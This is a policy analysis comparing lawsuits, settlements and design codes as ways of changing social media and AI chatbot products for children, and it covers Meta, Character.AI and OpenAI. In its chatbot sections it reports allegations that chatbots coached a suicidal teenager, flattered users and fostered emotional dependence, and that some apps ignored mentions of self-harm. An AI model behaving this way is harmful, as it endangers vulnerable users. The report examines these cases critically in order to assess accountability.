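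## Social media and children: court settlements compared with design codes

Social media is the most nearly complete comparison of lawsuits and regulation for software that children use. Courts and regulators have both pressed the same few companies to change features that critics blame for lost sleep, depression and compulsive use.

### How the lawsuits got round the legal shield

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects technology companies from legal responsibility for what their users post. If a girl developed an eating disorder after Instagram showed her posts that praised starvation, a suit over the posts would probably fail before trial. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) explains that lawyers in Los Angeles instead challenged how the companies had designed their platforms, including infinite scroll,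 constant notifications, autoplaying videos and beauty filters. They compared the apps to a "digital casino".

The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube asked the jury whether the company was negligent in the platform's "design or operation", and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. It also asked whether YouTube should have known that the design was likely to be dangerous to a minor. The jury did not have to blame any particular post or find that the app was the only cause of the harm.

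Design and content are hard to separate. The harm from infinite scroll depends partly on what people have posted, because an endless feed of dull posts would not keep users awake. A higher court could still decide that some design claims are really claims about content.

### The verdicts of March 2026

The Los Angeles plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM, said she had become addicted to the apps as a child. TikTok and Snap settled just before the trial (Claims Journal, 2026). The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days and found both Meta and YouTube negligent (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). It awarded $3m in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1m against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Law360, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in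 appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies had appealed by July.

A day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375m for misleading users about the safety of its platforms, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. The case was a state enforcement suit. By August the judgment had grown to nearly $1bn, according to EPIC, a privacy group. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) notes that the judge also ordered design changes.

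The $6m verdict was small for Meta and Google, but it made thousands of similar claims more threatening. In May, Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube settled with a Kentucky school district that had sought more than $60m. Fortune (2026) reports that the financial terms were secret and that 1,200 other districts still had cases. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that a second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection in the autumn, after Meta and then Snap settled. These settlements seem to have been mainly about money, so they are weak evidence that private suits directly make the apps safer. The suits may still have helped the states by showing Meta what juries might do.

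### What Meta agreed to in August 2026

On 18 August, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland, in a case that many other states had joined. Eight days later, Meta settled with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. (That makes 51 attorneys general, but Meta and some news reports count 52.) The judge approved the settlement within hours, according to Michigan Public (2026).

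Meta agreed to pay up to about $17.1bn, of which about $12bn is guaranteed, and admitted no wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Meta's own figure is about $18bn, which appears to include a separate deal with Texas that AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) also covers. Meta will pay in annual instalments over ten years, and the total equals roughly three months of its profit.

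The table lists the main changes for users under 18, as described in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026).

| Change | On by default? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours a day, across Facebook and Instagram combined | Yes, and only a parent can lift it | Excludes direct messages |
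| No access from midnight to 6am | Yes, and only a parent can lift it | Excludes direct messages |
| No notifications at night or in school hours | Yes | Direct messages still get through in school hours |
| Hidden counts of likes | Yes | Other apps still show them |
| No cosmetic-surgery or extreme-makeup filters | Yes | Other apps may offer them |
| Feed that Meta does not personalise | No | A teenager or parent must choose it |
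| Autoplay off | No, by Meta's account | A teenager or parent must choose it |
| Prompts after every 15 minutes of continuous use | Yes | A teenager can presumably ignore them |

The time limits are the strongest part of the deal. They are on by default, a teenager cannot switch them off alone, and Meta says it will count time across all the accounts it detects belong to the same person. They also cost Meta more than a warning would, because they work by reducing use of its apps.

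The changes to the feed, which was central to the complaint, are much weaker, and infinite scroll stays. Few teenagers are likely to switch to the new feed, and Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson that users tend to dislike a purely chronological one. She would have preferred a feed that lets people choose the topics.

Nearly all the protections in the table depend on Meta knowing who is under 18, so a fourteen-year-old whom Meta takes for an adult doesn't get them. The settlement therefore gives Meta a year to introduce age assurance (methods of estimating or verifying users' ages) that can tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart with a required level of accuracy. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology worries that this will make Meta collect more data about everyone.

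If Meta's rivals accept similar duties, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and its night-time block runs from 10pm to 7am. Meta will also release about $5.3bn of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour limit, a night-time block and age assurance, and each pay a matching sum. Half of Meta's $5.3bn is tied to each company. If both agreed, the states would collect roughly $16bn more in total, so they have a strong financial reason to pursue both. Meta would pay more, but it would no longer lose teenagers' time to apps without limits.

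Most of the terms last ten years, and a court can enforce them. They apply only in the participating states and territories. Florida and New Mexico did not join, and neither did Texas, which has its own deal, according to News From The States.

### The independent auditor, and why Meta needs one

Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on an outside auditor. The auditor can examine raw data, internal documents and systems, and question staff. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the public will get summaries of the findings. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the full reports seem to be confidential. Parents and researchers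 will therefore probably not see the data.

Earlier tests show why someone should check the safety features that companies announce. In September 2025, Arturo Béjar, who used to work on child safety at Meta, published a review of Instagram's teen protections with academics from New York University and Northeastern University and several child-safety groups. They listed 53 safety features Meta had announced and were able to try 47 using test accounts.

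| Result | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffective or no longer available | 30 | 64% |
| Reduced harm, but with limitations | 9 | 19% |
| Worked as described | 8 | 17% |

For example, Instagram was supposed to hide searches about suicide and eating disorders, but its autocomplete still suggested terms that led to such material. Meta replied that the report misrepresented its efforts and misstated how its tools worked. It said teenagers who had these protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night.

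The review weighted every feature equally, so a broken reminder counted as much as a working default private account. The share of features that worked therefore does not measure how much harm Instagram prevented. Béjar is also a prominent critic who later testified for the states against Meta, and the groups involved campaign for stricter rules. Still, anyone with a test account can repeat this kind of test, whereas Meta's reply relied on data that outsiders cannot see. Some of the failures were also so basic that the scoring method hardly matters.

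A safety feature can also work as described and protect almost nobody because so few people use it. At the Oakland trial, the states questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", which reminded teenagers to close the app. Meta had promoted it, but very few teenagers used it. The new 15-minute prompts will appear by default, although prompts that are easy to dismiss may not change much.

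### Turning point or expensive compromise

James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the deal "proof that the prospect of paying real money works". He credited both damaging evidence at the trial and legislation pending in California. New Jersey had adopted a law that month with many of the same restrictions, according to News From The States.

Béjar said the settlement "addresses but does not solve" serious problems and should not reassure parents. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law said it relied too heavily on parents to police their children instead of changing the default algorithms. Her criticism seems fair for the feed but less so for the time limits, which need no action from a parent.

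Settling also kept further trial evidence from the public. Meta's internal research, which the states had obtained through discovery, was central to their case, and Mark Zuckerberg had yet to testify. Holly Grosshans, a lawyer at Common Sense Media, told Jackson that the group would have preferred the trial to continue so that the public could hear more. The states gave up some of that openness for changes they could get within months rather than after years of appeals.

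### The First Amendment objection

A law that stops a sixteen-year-old from reading lawful posts after midnight restricts speech, so under the First Amendment a US state has to justify it in court, and judges have blocked some laws of this kind. A settlement avoids that test because the company has agreed to the restriction. According to AEI, critics say the states obtained terms they "could never legislate" and call the result "regulatory capture via litigation".

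The objection is partly that people affected by the settlement may have no say in it. Ruane told Jackson that it is unclear whether anyone can challenge the settlement, including users who lose access to something they want to read. Ruane also fears that Meta's duty to keep sexual content from minors could lead the company to remove material about LGBTQ+ identity or reproductive health. A legislature would have had to debate these problems in public, while Meta and the states negotiated in private for more than two years.

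Capture is a concern because Meta helped to write terms that the states now want its rivals to accept. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thinks Meta is trying to shift the whole industry towards strict age verification and might succeed. The terms are not necessarily bad for children, but they probably suit large companies, which can afford elaborate age checks, better than small ones.

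The First Amendment objection applies less to the settlement's ban on misleading claims about Meta's safety features, because the amendment gives little protection to misleading commercial claims. The objection is strongest against the limits on what teenagers can read and when, which are also the terms most likely to reduce use. If YouTube or TikTok refuses to sign, a state that wants the same limits would need a court order or a law, and would then face the constitutional question that Meta's agreement avoided.

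### What Britain's children's code changed

Britain chose regulation earlier. Its Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, sets 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use. Services should give children high privacy settings by default, switch off location tracking, and avoid design tricks that encourage them to give up privacy. The code interprets data-protection law, and the Information Commissioner's Office can fine companies that break that law. Companies had until 2 September 2021 to comply.

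That July, Instagram began making new accounts private by default for users under 16 in some countries and under 18 in others. Meta, then called Facebook, also limited how advertisers could target teenagers. In August, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for users under 18, and TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late in the evening. Many of these changes applied well beyond Britain.

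In a 2024 report for a research centre at the London School of Economics, Steve Wood counted 128 changes to children's safety and privacy that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had announced since 2017. Of these, 42 came in 2021. This is unusually good evidence that a rule prompted design changes, because so many came just before the deadline.

There were other pressures at the time, but the best-known ones came slightly too late to explain what happened that summer. *The Wall Street Journal* published its reports on Meta's internal research in September 2021, and the states opened their joint investigation that November, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). However, 44 attorneys general had already urged Facebook in May 2021 to drop its plans for a children's version of Instagram.

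Wood's count relies on companies' announcements, and the tests of Instagram show that announced features may not work. It also measures what companies did rather than whether harm to children fell. Wood was a deputy commissioner at the office that wrote the code, so he had some reason to view it favourably. The changes that set a safer default are more convincing than the total, because they did not depend on a child finding a setting.

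The timing suggests that a privacy code led YouTube to turn autoplay off for teenagers in 2021. In the settlement five years later, by Meta's account, billions of dollars in liability led the company only to let teenagers turn autoplay off themselves. However, the code did not produce anything as strict as a two-hour limit.

California copied much of the British code in 2022, but a federal judge blocked the law on First Amendment grounds before it could take effect. A design code may therefore work well for changing products in Britain but be hard to use in the United States.

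### Age limits in Britain and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act goes beyond data protection. Since 25 July 2025, it has required services that allow pornography or material encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders to use highly effective age checks to keep children away from it. Ofcom, the media regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

The early evidence shows both compliance and evasion. Ofcom found that visits to pornography sites fell by about a third in the months after the deadline. But the number of people using virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose from about 650,000 a day to a peak of more than 1.4 million in August 2025, before falling to about 900,000 by November. People who use a VPN may still visit a site but not be counted in the British figures, so the fall in visits overstates the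 effect. Many of the new VPN users were presumably adults who did not want to prove their age, so the increase does not measure how many children got round the checks.

Australia set a simpler rule. Since 10 December 2025, ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies, but not children or parents, face fines of up to A$49.5m. By mid-January the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

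The number of accounts removed is a poor measure of how many children stopped using social media. Australia has roughly 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so the platforms removed nearly two accounts per child. Some children had accounts on several platforms, and some of the accounts were probably inactive. The regulator also acknowledged that some under-age accounts were still active.

Teenagers described getting past the checks within days, for example by passing a face scan or borrowing an older person's face. Face scans are least reliable for people close to the age limit, who are also the most likely to try to get past them. Others downloaded smaller apps that the government had not yet named. A child can also watch YouTube without an account, but without any protections attached to one. Delaying accounts may still help younger children, especially if their friends are not on the platforms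 either, but only studies of children's sleep, mood and actual use can show whether it does.

### Speed, coverage, detail and verification

The table compares the Meta settlement with the British code and the Australian law.

| | Meta settlement | Children's Code | Australian age limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach companies | 4 years 9 months, from investigation to settlement | 3 years 3 months, from statute to deadline | About a year, from statute to deadline |
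| Rivals covered | None, unless they agree or lose in court | All services likely to be used by children | Ten large platforms at first |
| Detail | Hours, features and response times | Mostly broad standards | One clear age limit, with the method left to companies |
| Outside checks | Auditor with access to internal data | Regulator's investigations | Regulator's demands for account figures |

**Speed** depends on the starting date used. The Online Safety Act's duties to children began to apply 21 months after Parliament passed the act, but more than six years after the government published its plans. Lawsuits can influence a company before they end. Meta introduced Teen Accounts, which apply stricter settings automatically, in September 2024, eleven months after the states sued. Several countries were preparing new laws by then, so the suits may not have been the main reason. Australia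 still acted much faster than was possible through either American route, although the rule it chose was simple to write and has proved easy to evade.

The settlement's biggest weakness is that it does not cover every app teenagers use. Meta says that teenagers who face limits on one app "simply move to another". Meta has an interest in saying this because it wants its competitors to face the same limits, but the Australian experience suggests that it is at least partly true. The British code applied to TikTok, YouTube and Instagram on the same day, which no lawsuit has done.

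The settlement is more specific than the code. For instance, it requires Meta to respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content, which an auditor can check by counting. The code's instruction to consider a child's best interests leaves a company far more room to argue about whether it has complied. Two years of negotiation with technical experts and access to internal documents probably helped the states write terms that fit Meta's products.

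The settlement also provides the best outside verification, at least as written. The auditor has the kind of access that New York's auditors of hiring software lacked, and a judge can enforce the terms. A regulator with the same access could check every company and publish more of what it found, but neither the British code nor the Australian law requires a standing audit like this.

None of this yet shows whether children are better off. Ideally, researchers would compare teenagers in the states that settled with teenagers elsewhere, but Texas has its own deal and New Mexico has its own court order. Only Florida is left, and it would be a poor control group because it restricts children's accounts by statute. Meta's records of how much teenagers use its apps before and after the limits begin may be more useful, if the auditor is allowed to publish them.

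## What chatbot makers changed after they were sued

Meta's settlement with the states lists the changes it must make. No chatbot maker seems to have accepted similar public terms, so the effect of lawsuits on chatbots is harder to see. The main evidence is the order of lawsuits and product changes, and Character.AI and OpenAI have the longest records.

### Character.AI from the first suit to the teen ban

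Character.AI lets people talk to characters that other users have created, including celebrities, cartoon figures and supposed therapists. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with the characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had just rehired the founders in a $2.7bn deal, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026).

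| Date | Legal or official event | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Crisis-line pop-up, reminder after an hour of use, stricter filtering for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue on the 9th | Separate model for teenagers, announced on the 12th |
| March 2025 | Garcia's case continues | Parental Insights, a weekly email about a teenager's use |
| May 2025 | Judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | No new limit on teenagers |
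| September 2025 | More families sue, and a federal agency demands information | No new limit on teenagers |
| October–November 2025 | Senators propose banning AI companions for minors | End of open-ended chat for under-18s |
| January 2026 | Families agree to settle, and Kentucky sues | Teen ban stays in place |
| October 2026 | Company files for bankruptcy | Ban remains voluntary |

The first two changes quickly followed the suits. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* dates the October changes to the day Garcia sued, and TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* notes that the company linked to them from a message of condolence. Such features take more than a day to design and test, so the company must have started work earlier, though the suit may have determined when it announced them.

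The December model is better evidence that a lawsuit changed the product itself. Character.AI said it had developed the model in the previous month, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). That would put the work after Garcia's suit but before the Texas one. Garcia's suit is therefore the more plausible cause, even though the announcement came three days after the Texas suit.

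Parental Insights was a weaker measure. It worked only if the teenager chose to add a parent's email address. The parent could then see which characters the teenager had talked to and for how long, but could not read the conversations.

In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write, as it protects a novel or a video game. The judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product in claims about its design, but not in claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling made a trial, then planned for November 2026, much more likely. The company's next major change came five months later, which is later than one might have expected if legal risk alone had driven its decisions.

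### Why Character.AI stopped teenagers from chatting

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, they could chat for two hours a day at first, and less over the following weeks. They could still make videos and stories with the characters. Unlike a new warning, the ban lost the company users. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that it affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users. The share may be higher, since some teenagers give a false age.

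The company said it had seen news reports and "received questions from regulators" about what teenagers might encounter. It also cited advice from safety experts and parents. Futurism points out that the announcement never mentioned the lawsuits. That omission is weak evidence that the lawsuits played no part, because a defendant has good reason not to link a safety change to the claims against it. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster (2025) thought the timing suggested that litigation had prompted the change.

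The timing of the announcement is somewhat stronger evidence for the influence of regulators than of lawsuits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, had demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies seven weeks earlier, and the senators had proposed their bill the day before. Garcia's suit was already a year old, although other families had sued in September.

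However, the lawsuits had helped draw regulators' attention. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General, says that several states began investigating after the 2024 suit over Setzer's death. Kathleen Farley, a critic of regulation at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, called the ban self-regulation but said other companies might follow because of government probes and public outcry that the litigation had generated. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) also quotes Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, who said he had not seen a company take responsibility this way in 30 years of litigation.

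A lawsuit against a rival may have mattered too. Mashable reports that Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, referred to OpenAI's admission that long conversations can become unpredictable. OpenAI made that admission after a teenage user's suicide, on the day the teenager's parents sued the company.

The ban is on by default and removes the most dangerous part of the app for any teenager the app identifies, but it leaves the characters unchanged. In *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025), Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, who represents several of the families, said that adults can also become emotionally dependent on the app and that the ban did nothing about the features that encourage this. She also worried about teenagers suddenly losing a chatbot they depended on, though the gradual reduction in hours may have made the loss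 a little less abrupt.

### What happens to a voluntary fix in a bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American company keep operating while a court supervises its debts or sale. It owed more than $50m, and Disney had made an opening bid of $20m, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In its filing the company blamed high development costs, and in public it referred to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Lawsuits probably contributed, but the company also ran expensive models and had lost its founders, so it might well have failed anyway.

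Disney wanted only a licence to use the technology. A separate bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, backed by a New York investment firm, offered $10m for the app and its user data. The court planned an auction for 1 December in case anyone offered more. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, citing the states' filings, reports that the data include conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

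Two days after the bankruptcy filing, forty attorneys general warned the court that Character.AI's limits on minors were incomplete, that users could get round them, and that a buyer could reverse them. They were concerned that no order required anyone to keep the limits. A new owner that had paid $10m for a shrinking app would have an obvious reason to let teenagers back in. The states reserved the right to oppose any sale and persuaded the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman. Making the limits a binding condition of sale would do more to preserve them than either of those steps.

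The two bids totaled $30m, well below the company's debts. The final price could be higher, and the company may have other assets. But anyone with an unpaid claim now has to compete with the other creditors, so further claims do little to deter the company (the judgment-proof problem). Families in the earlier cases could also pursue Google, an option most victims of a small companion app would not have.

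### OpenAI before and after the Raine suit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. The table begins before the lawsuit because OpenAI had already started making some of its changes.

| Date | Legal or official event | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | No death suit yet | Withdrawal of an overly flattering update to the GPT-4o model |
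| Early August 2025 | No death suit yet | Reminders to take breaks |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue | Post promising parental controls and better crisis responses |
| September 2025 | FTC demands information on the 11th | Parental controls, on the 29th |
| October 2025 | Raine case continues | GPT-5 retrained for crisis conversations |
| November–December 2025 | Seven more suits, then one over a murder-suicide | New written rules for how models treat under-18s |
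| January–February 2026 | Court coordinates the California cases | Age prediction, then retirement of GPT-4o |
| June 2026 | Florida sues, and 42 states send a subpoena | No matching change |
| August 2026 | Investigations and private suits continue | ChatGPT for Teens, on the 18th |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue | Too soon to tell |

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes that OpenAI published its August post on the same day as the Raine suit. In the post, OpenAI said recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises made it important to share its plans now. That comes close to saying that the deaths, or the attention they received, affected the timing. OpenAI released parental controls 34 days later, but they are off until a parent and teenager link their accounts.

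ChatGPT's age prediction, which began on 20 January 2026, works without parents' involvement. The software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the hours the person is active and the age they gave. If it classifies the user as a minor, ChatGPT restricts sexual and violent role play, depictions of self-harm and several other kinds of content. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age with a selfie. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the company applies the safer settings when it is unsure.

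The same post gives a second motive for sorting users by age, which is to "treat adults like adults". Three months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that verified adults would be able to generate erotica. OpenAI would therefore have had a commercial reason to build age prediction even if nobody had sued.

ChatGPT for Teens combines many of these earlier changes and turns them on automatically for anyone who says they are 13 to 17 or whom the software estimates to be under 18. Under OpenAI's rules for the product, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents with linked accounts can now also receive alerts about eating disorders. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), much of which is about homework, attributes all this to the company's commitments to teenagers' safety and learning,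 and mentions no lawsuit or investigation.

### What the Raines asked for

Besides money, the Raines asked the court to order specific changes, so their demands can be compared with what OpenAI has introduced.

| The Raines' demand | OpenAI's nearest change |
|---|---|
| Verify every user's age | Estimate age, and verify only those who dispute the estimate |
| Parental controls for all minors | Controls for linked accounts |
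| Tell parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts | Alerts for linked accounts, in limited high-risk situations |
| End conversations about suicide methods automatically | No mention in the launch of ChatGPT for Teens |
| Quarterly audits by an independent monitor | OpenAI's own tests |

The overlap in the first three rows is some evidence that the suit influenced what OpenAI built, though child-safety groups had been asking for similar things. In each case OpenAI chose a milder version. It may have good reasons not to end conversations automatically, since cutting off a suicidal teenager could do harm, but its lack of an outside monitor is harder to defend.

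All five demands mainly concern minors, and so do OpenAI's most prominent changes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages of the five people who died in the early cases discussed in the motion for coordination: 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Parental controls and a teen mode would not have covered the three adults. Later suits have moved further from child safety. In one, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule on which she reduced her medication before she died (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

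### Changes to the models

For adults, the important changes are to the models themselves. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was roughly 1.2 million people a week.

OpenAI also said that more than 170 clinicians had helped it improve GPT-5. On over 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the retrained model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. In a separate comparison, clinicians judged that the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o.

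These would be large improvements. The failure rate in the first test fell from 23% to 9%. But OpenAI chose the conversations for that test, defined a good answer and graded the results automatically. The conversations were also deliberately difficult, so the 9% does not mean that ChatGPT fails about 100,000 suicidal people every week. Since August 2026, OpenAI's reports on new models have included tests of how the models treat under-18s, which should at least make changes between models easier to see.

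OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the California cases, from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, within weeks of the order that coordinated those cases. The company gave a commercial reason, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that was still probably several hundred thousand people, and some were intensely attached to it.

OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o in early August 2025, before the Raines sued, but when paying users protested, it restored the model for them within days. This suggests that the company already planned to retire the model. Customers also pushed the company in the wrong direction, since some of them wanted the warmth that families now blame for deaths. Lawsuits can counter that demand, even when they don't start the change.

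### The cases against OpenAI

Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that one plaintiffs' lawyer opposed coordinating the California cases. Coordination can delay a family's case. The judge who granted it paused the cases until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026).

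Coordination has also left some questions before more than one judge. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut after long conversations with ChatGPT. Her estate sued in state court for damages and an order requiring safeguards, according to Fortune (2025). A federal case concerns his suicide. In April 2026 OpenAI failed to have that case paused, Daily Journal (2026) reports, so two courts could reach different conclusions about the same conversations.

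State attorneys general have added claims of deception. The eight states that sued in October object to the age rating OpenAI gave its app, its reassurances to parents and safeguards that users can easily evade. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but that each state filed in its own court. Iowa added a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

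Deception claims could discourage cosmetic fixes. If a state can seek penalties whenever a company advertises a safeguard that doesn't work, a useless warning banner exposes the company to penalties instead of giving it a cheap defence. The company could then make the safeguard work, which would be the best result. But if it only withdrew the claim, parents would know even less than they do now.

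### No finding of liability yet

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found a chatbot maker liable for a death or injury. Garcia's case would probably have been the first to go to trial, but the January settlement ended it ten months before the planned date. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families in San Francisco as still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. No firm date for a first trial there seems to be public.

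Causation will be hard to prove. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). His parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were and let them continue. Both accounts could be true, in which case a jury would have to decide whether a chatbot that repeatedly recommends help but keeps talking was a substantial cause of a death.

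Every change described here came before any judgment. The companies may have been responding to the risk of losing, to what the suits made public, or to something else.

### Lawsuits, publicity or existing plans

The case for lawsuits rests mostly on timing. Character.AI and OpenAI each announced safety measures on the day of their first major lawsuit over a death. Character.AI's teen model followed within about seven weeks and OpenAI's parental controls within about five, which is fast but feasible for work that began after a suit. OpenAI's controls also resembled what the Raines had asked for. Lawsuits most plausibly caused these two changes, more than any others.

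The effect of a lawsuit is hard to separate from the effect of publicity, because a complaint is itself news. Meta offers a partial comparison, since it made changes without facing a prominent death suit over its chatbots, although the FTC was investigating it and it was fighting the states over Instagram. In 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta disputed the examples but removed them, and announced that parents would be able to block its AI characters. Press reports and official attention can therefore lead to parental controls much like those that followed lawsuits.

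Some changes predated the suits. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o about a week after releasing it (Lawdragon, 2026), four months before the Raines sued. It introduced break reminders three weeks before their suit. OpenAI also seems to have already been planning to retire GPT-4o, though the lawsuits may have made that easier.

Lawsuits probably sped up several changes and helped start a few, often by attracting reporters and regulators who then also applied pressure. Character.AI's ban fits this pattern best. Fewer officials would have been questioning the company in 2025 if Garcia had not sued, and without any questions from officials it might have continued with pop-ups and weekly emails.

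### What discovery has revealed and settlements conceal

Internal documents could settle much of this. For example, a planning memo from July 2025 that scheduled parental controls for September would show that the Raines' lawsuit had not caused them, while an email from 27 August ordering engineers to build them would show that it had. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) explains that a company may have to hand over such records even if it eventually wins.

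Little of this material seems to have reached the public. The best-known evidence comes from the victims' conversations with chatbots. The Raines say in their complaint that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. OpenAI filed its fuller selection of the chats under seal, so outsiders cannot check which side quotes them more fairly. In the Soelberg case, the estate says OpenAI refused to provide the complete conversations, which the estate could get through discovery.

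Discovery can also be painful for the family. OpenAI asked the Raines for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial service, along with photographs and eulogies. This material may help explain what else was happening in his life, but such requests could deter other parents from suing.

The Character.AI bankruptcy has exposed some facts that the settled lawsuits did not. According to the states, the company assigned risk scores to users it had flagged, and the scores are among the data for sale. If so, it had some ability to identify people in danger. A trial might have shown when the scoring began, how accurate it was and what the company did when a child's score was high.

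The terms of the January settlement are confidential. Character.AI and the families' law firm issued a joint statement praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teen safety, AEI reports, but a statement negotiated as part of a settlement is poor evidence that a product is safe. The public does not know how much the company paid, which documents the families' lawyers saw, or whether the company promised to keep teenagers out of open-ended chat. Nine months later, the attorneys general still described the ban as voluntary, which suggests that the company made no such promise, or none that they could enforce against a buyer.

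## What chatbot makers changed after regulators and legislatures acted

Regulators often publish what they asked a company and how it replied, so their influence is easier to trace than that of a confidential settlement. The best comparison comes from Australia, because its regulator asked four chatbot makers the same questions on the same day.

### Australia's questions to four companion apps

On 16 October 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, sent legally binding notices requiring Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to explain how they had protected children between July and September. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that none of the four had robust age checks, and all relied on app-store ratings or on users stating their own age. It also found that Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not refer users who mentioned self-harm to help, and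 that Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation.

All four companies told eSafety that they considered self-harm and child-abuse material harmful or unlawful, so ignorance does not explain these gaps. By the time eSafety published its report on 24 March 2026 (MLex, *AI chatbots fail to protect children from online harm, Australian regulator says*, 2026), each company had responded differently.

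| Company | Response | Result for a child in Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Age assurance, and no chat for under-18s | No chat with characters, if the age check works |
| Nomi | A promise of better age checks and better detection of self-harm and abuse material | Nothing until Nomi delivers |
| Chai | A paywall, and redirection of some harmful messages | Harder to get in, and some protection for those who do |
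| Chub AI | Withdrawal from Australia | No access without a VPN |

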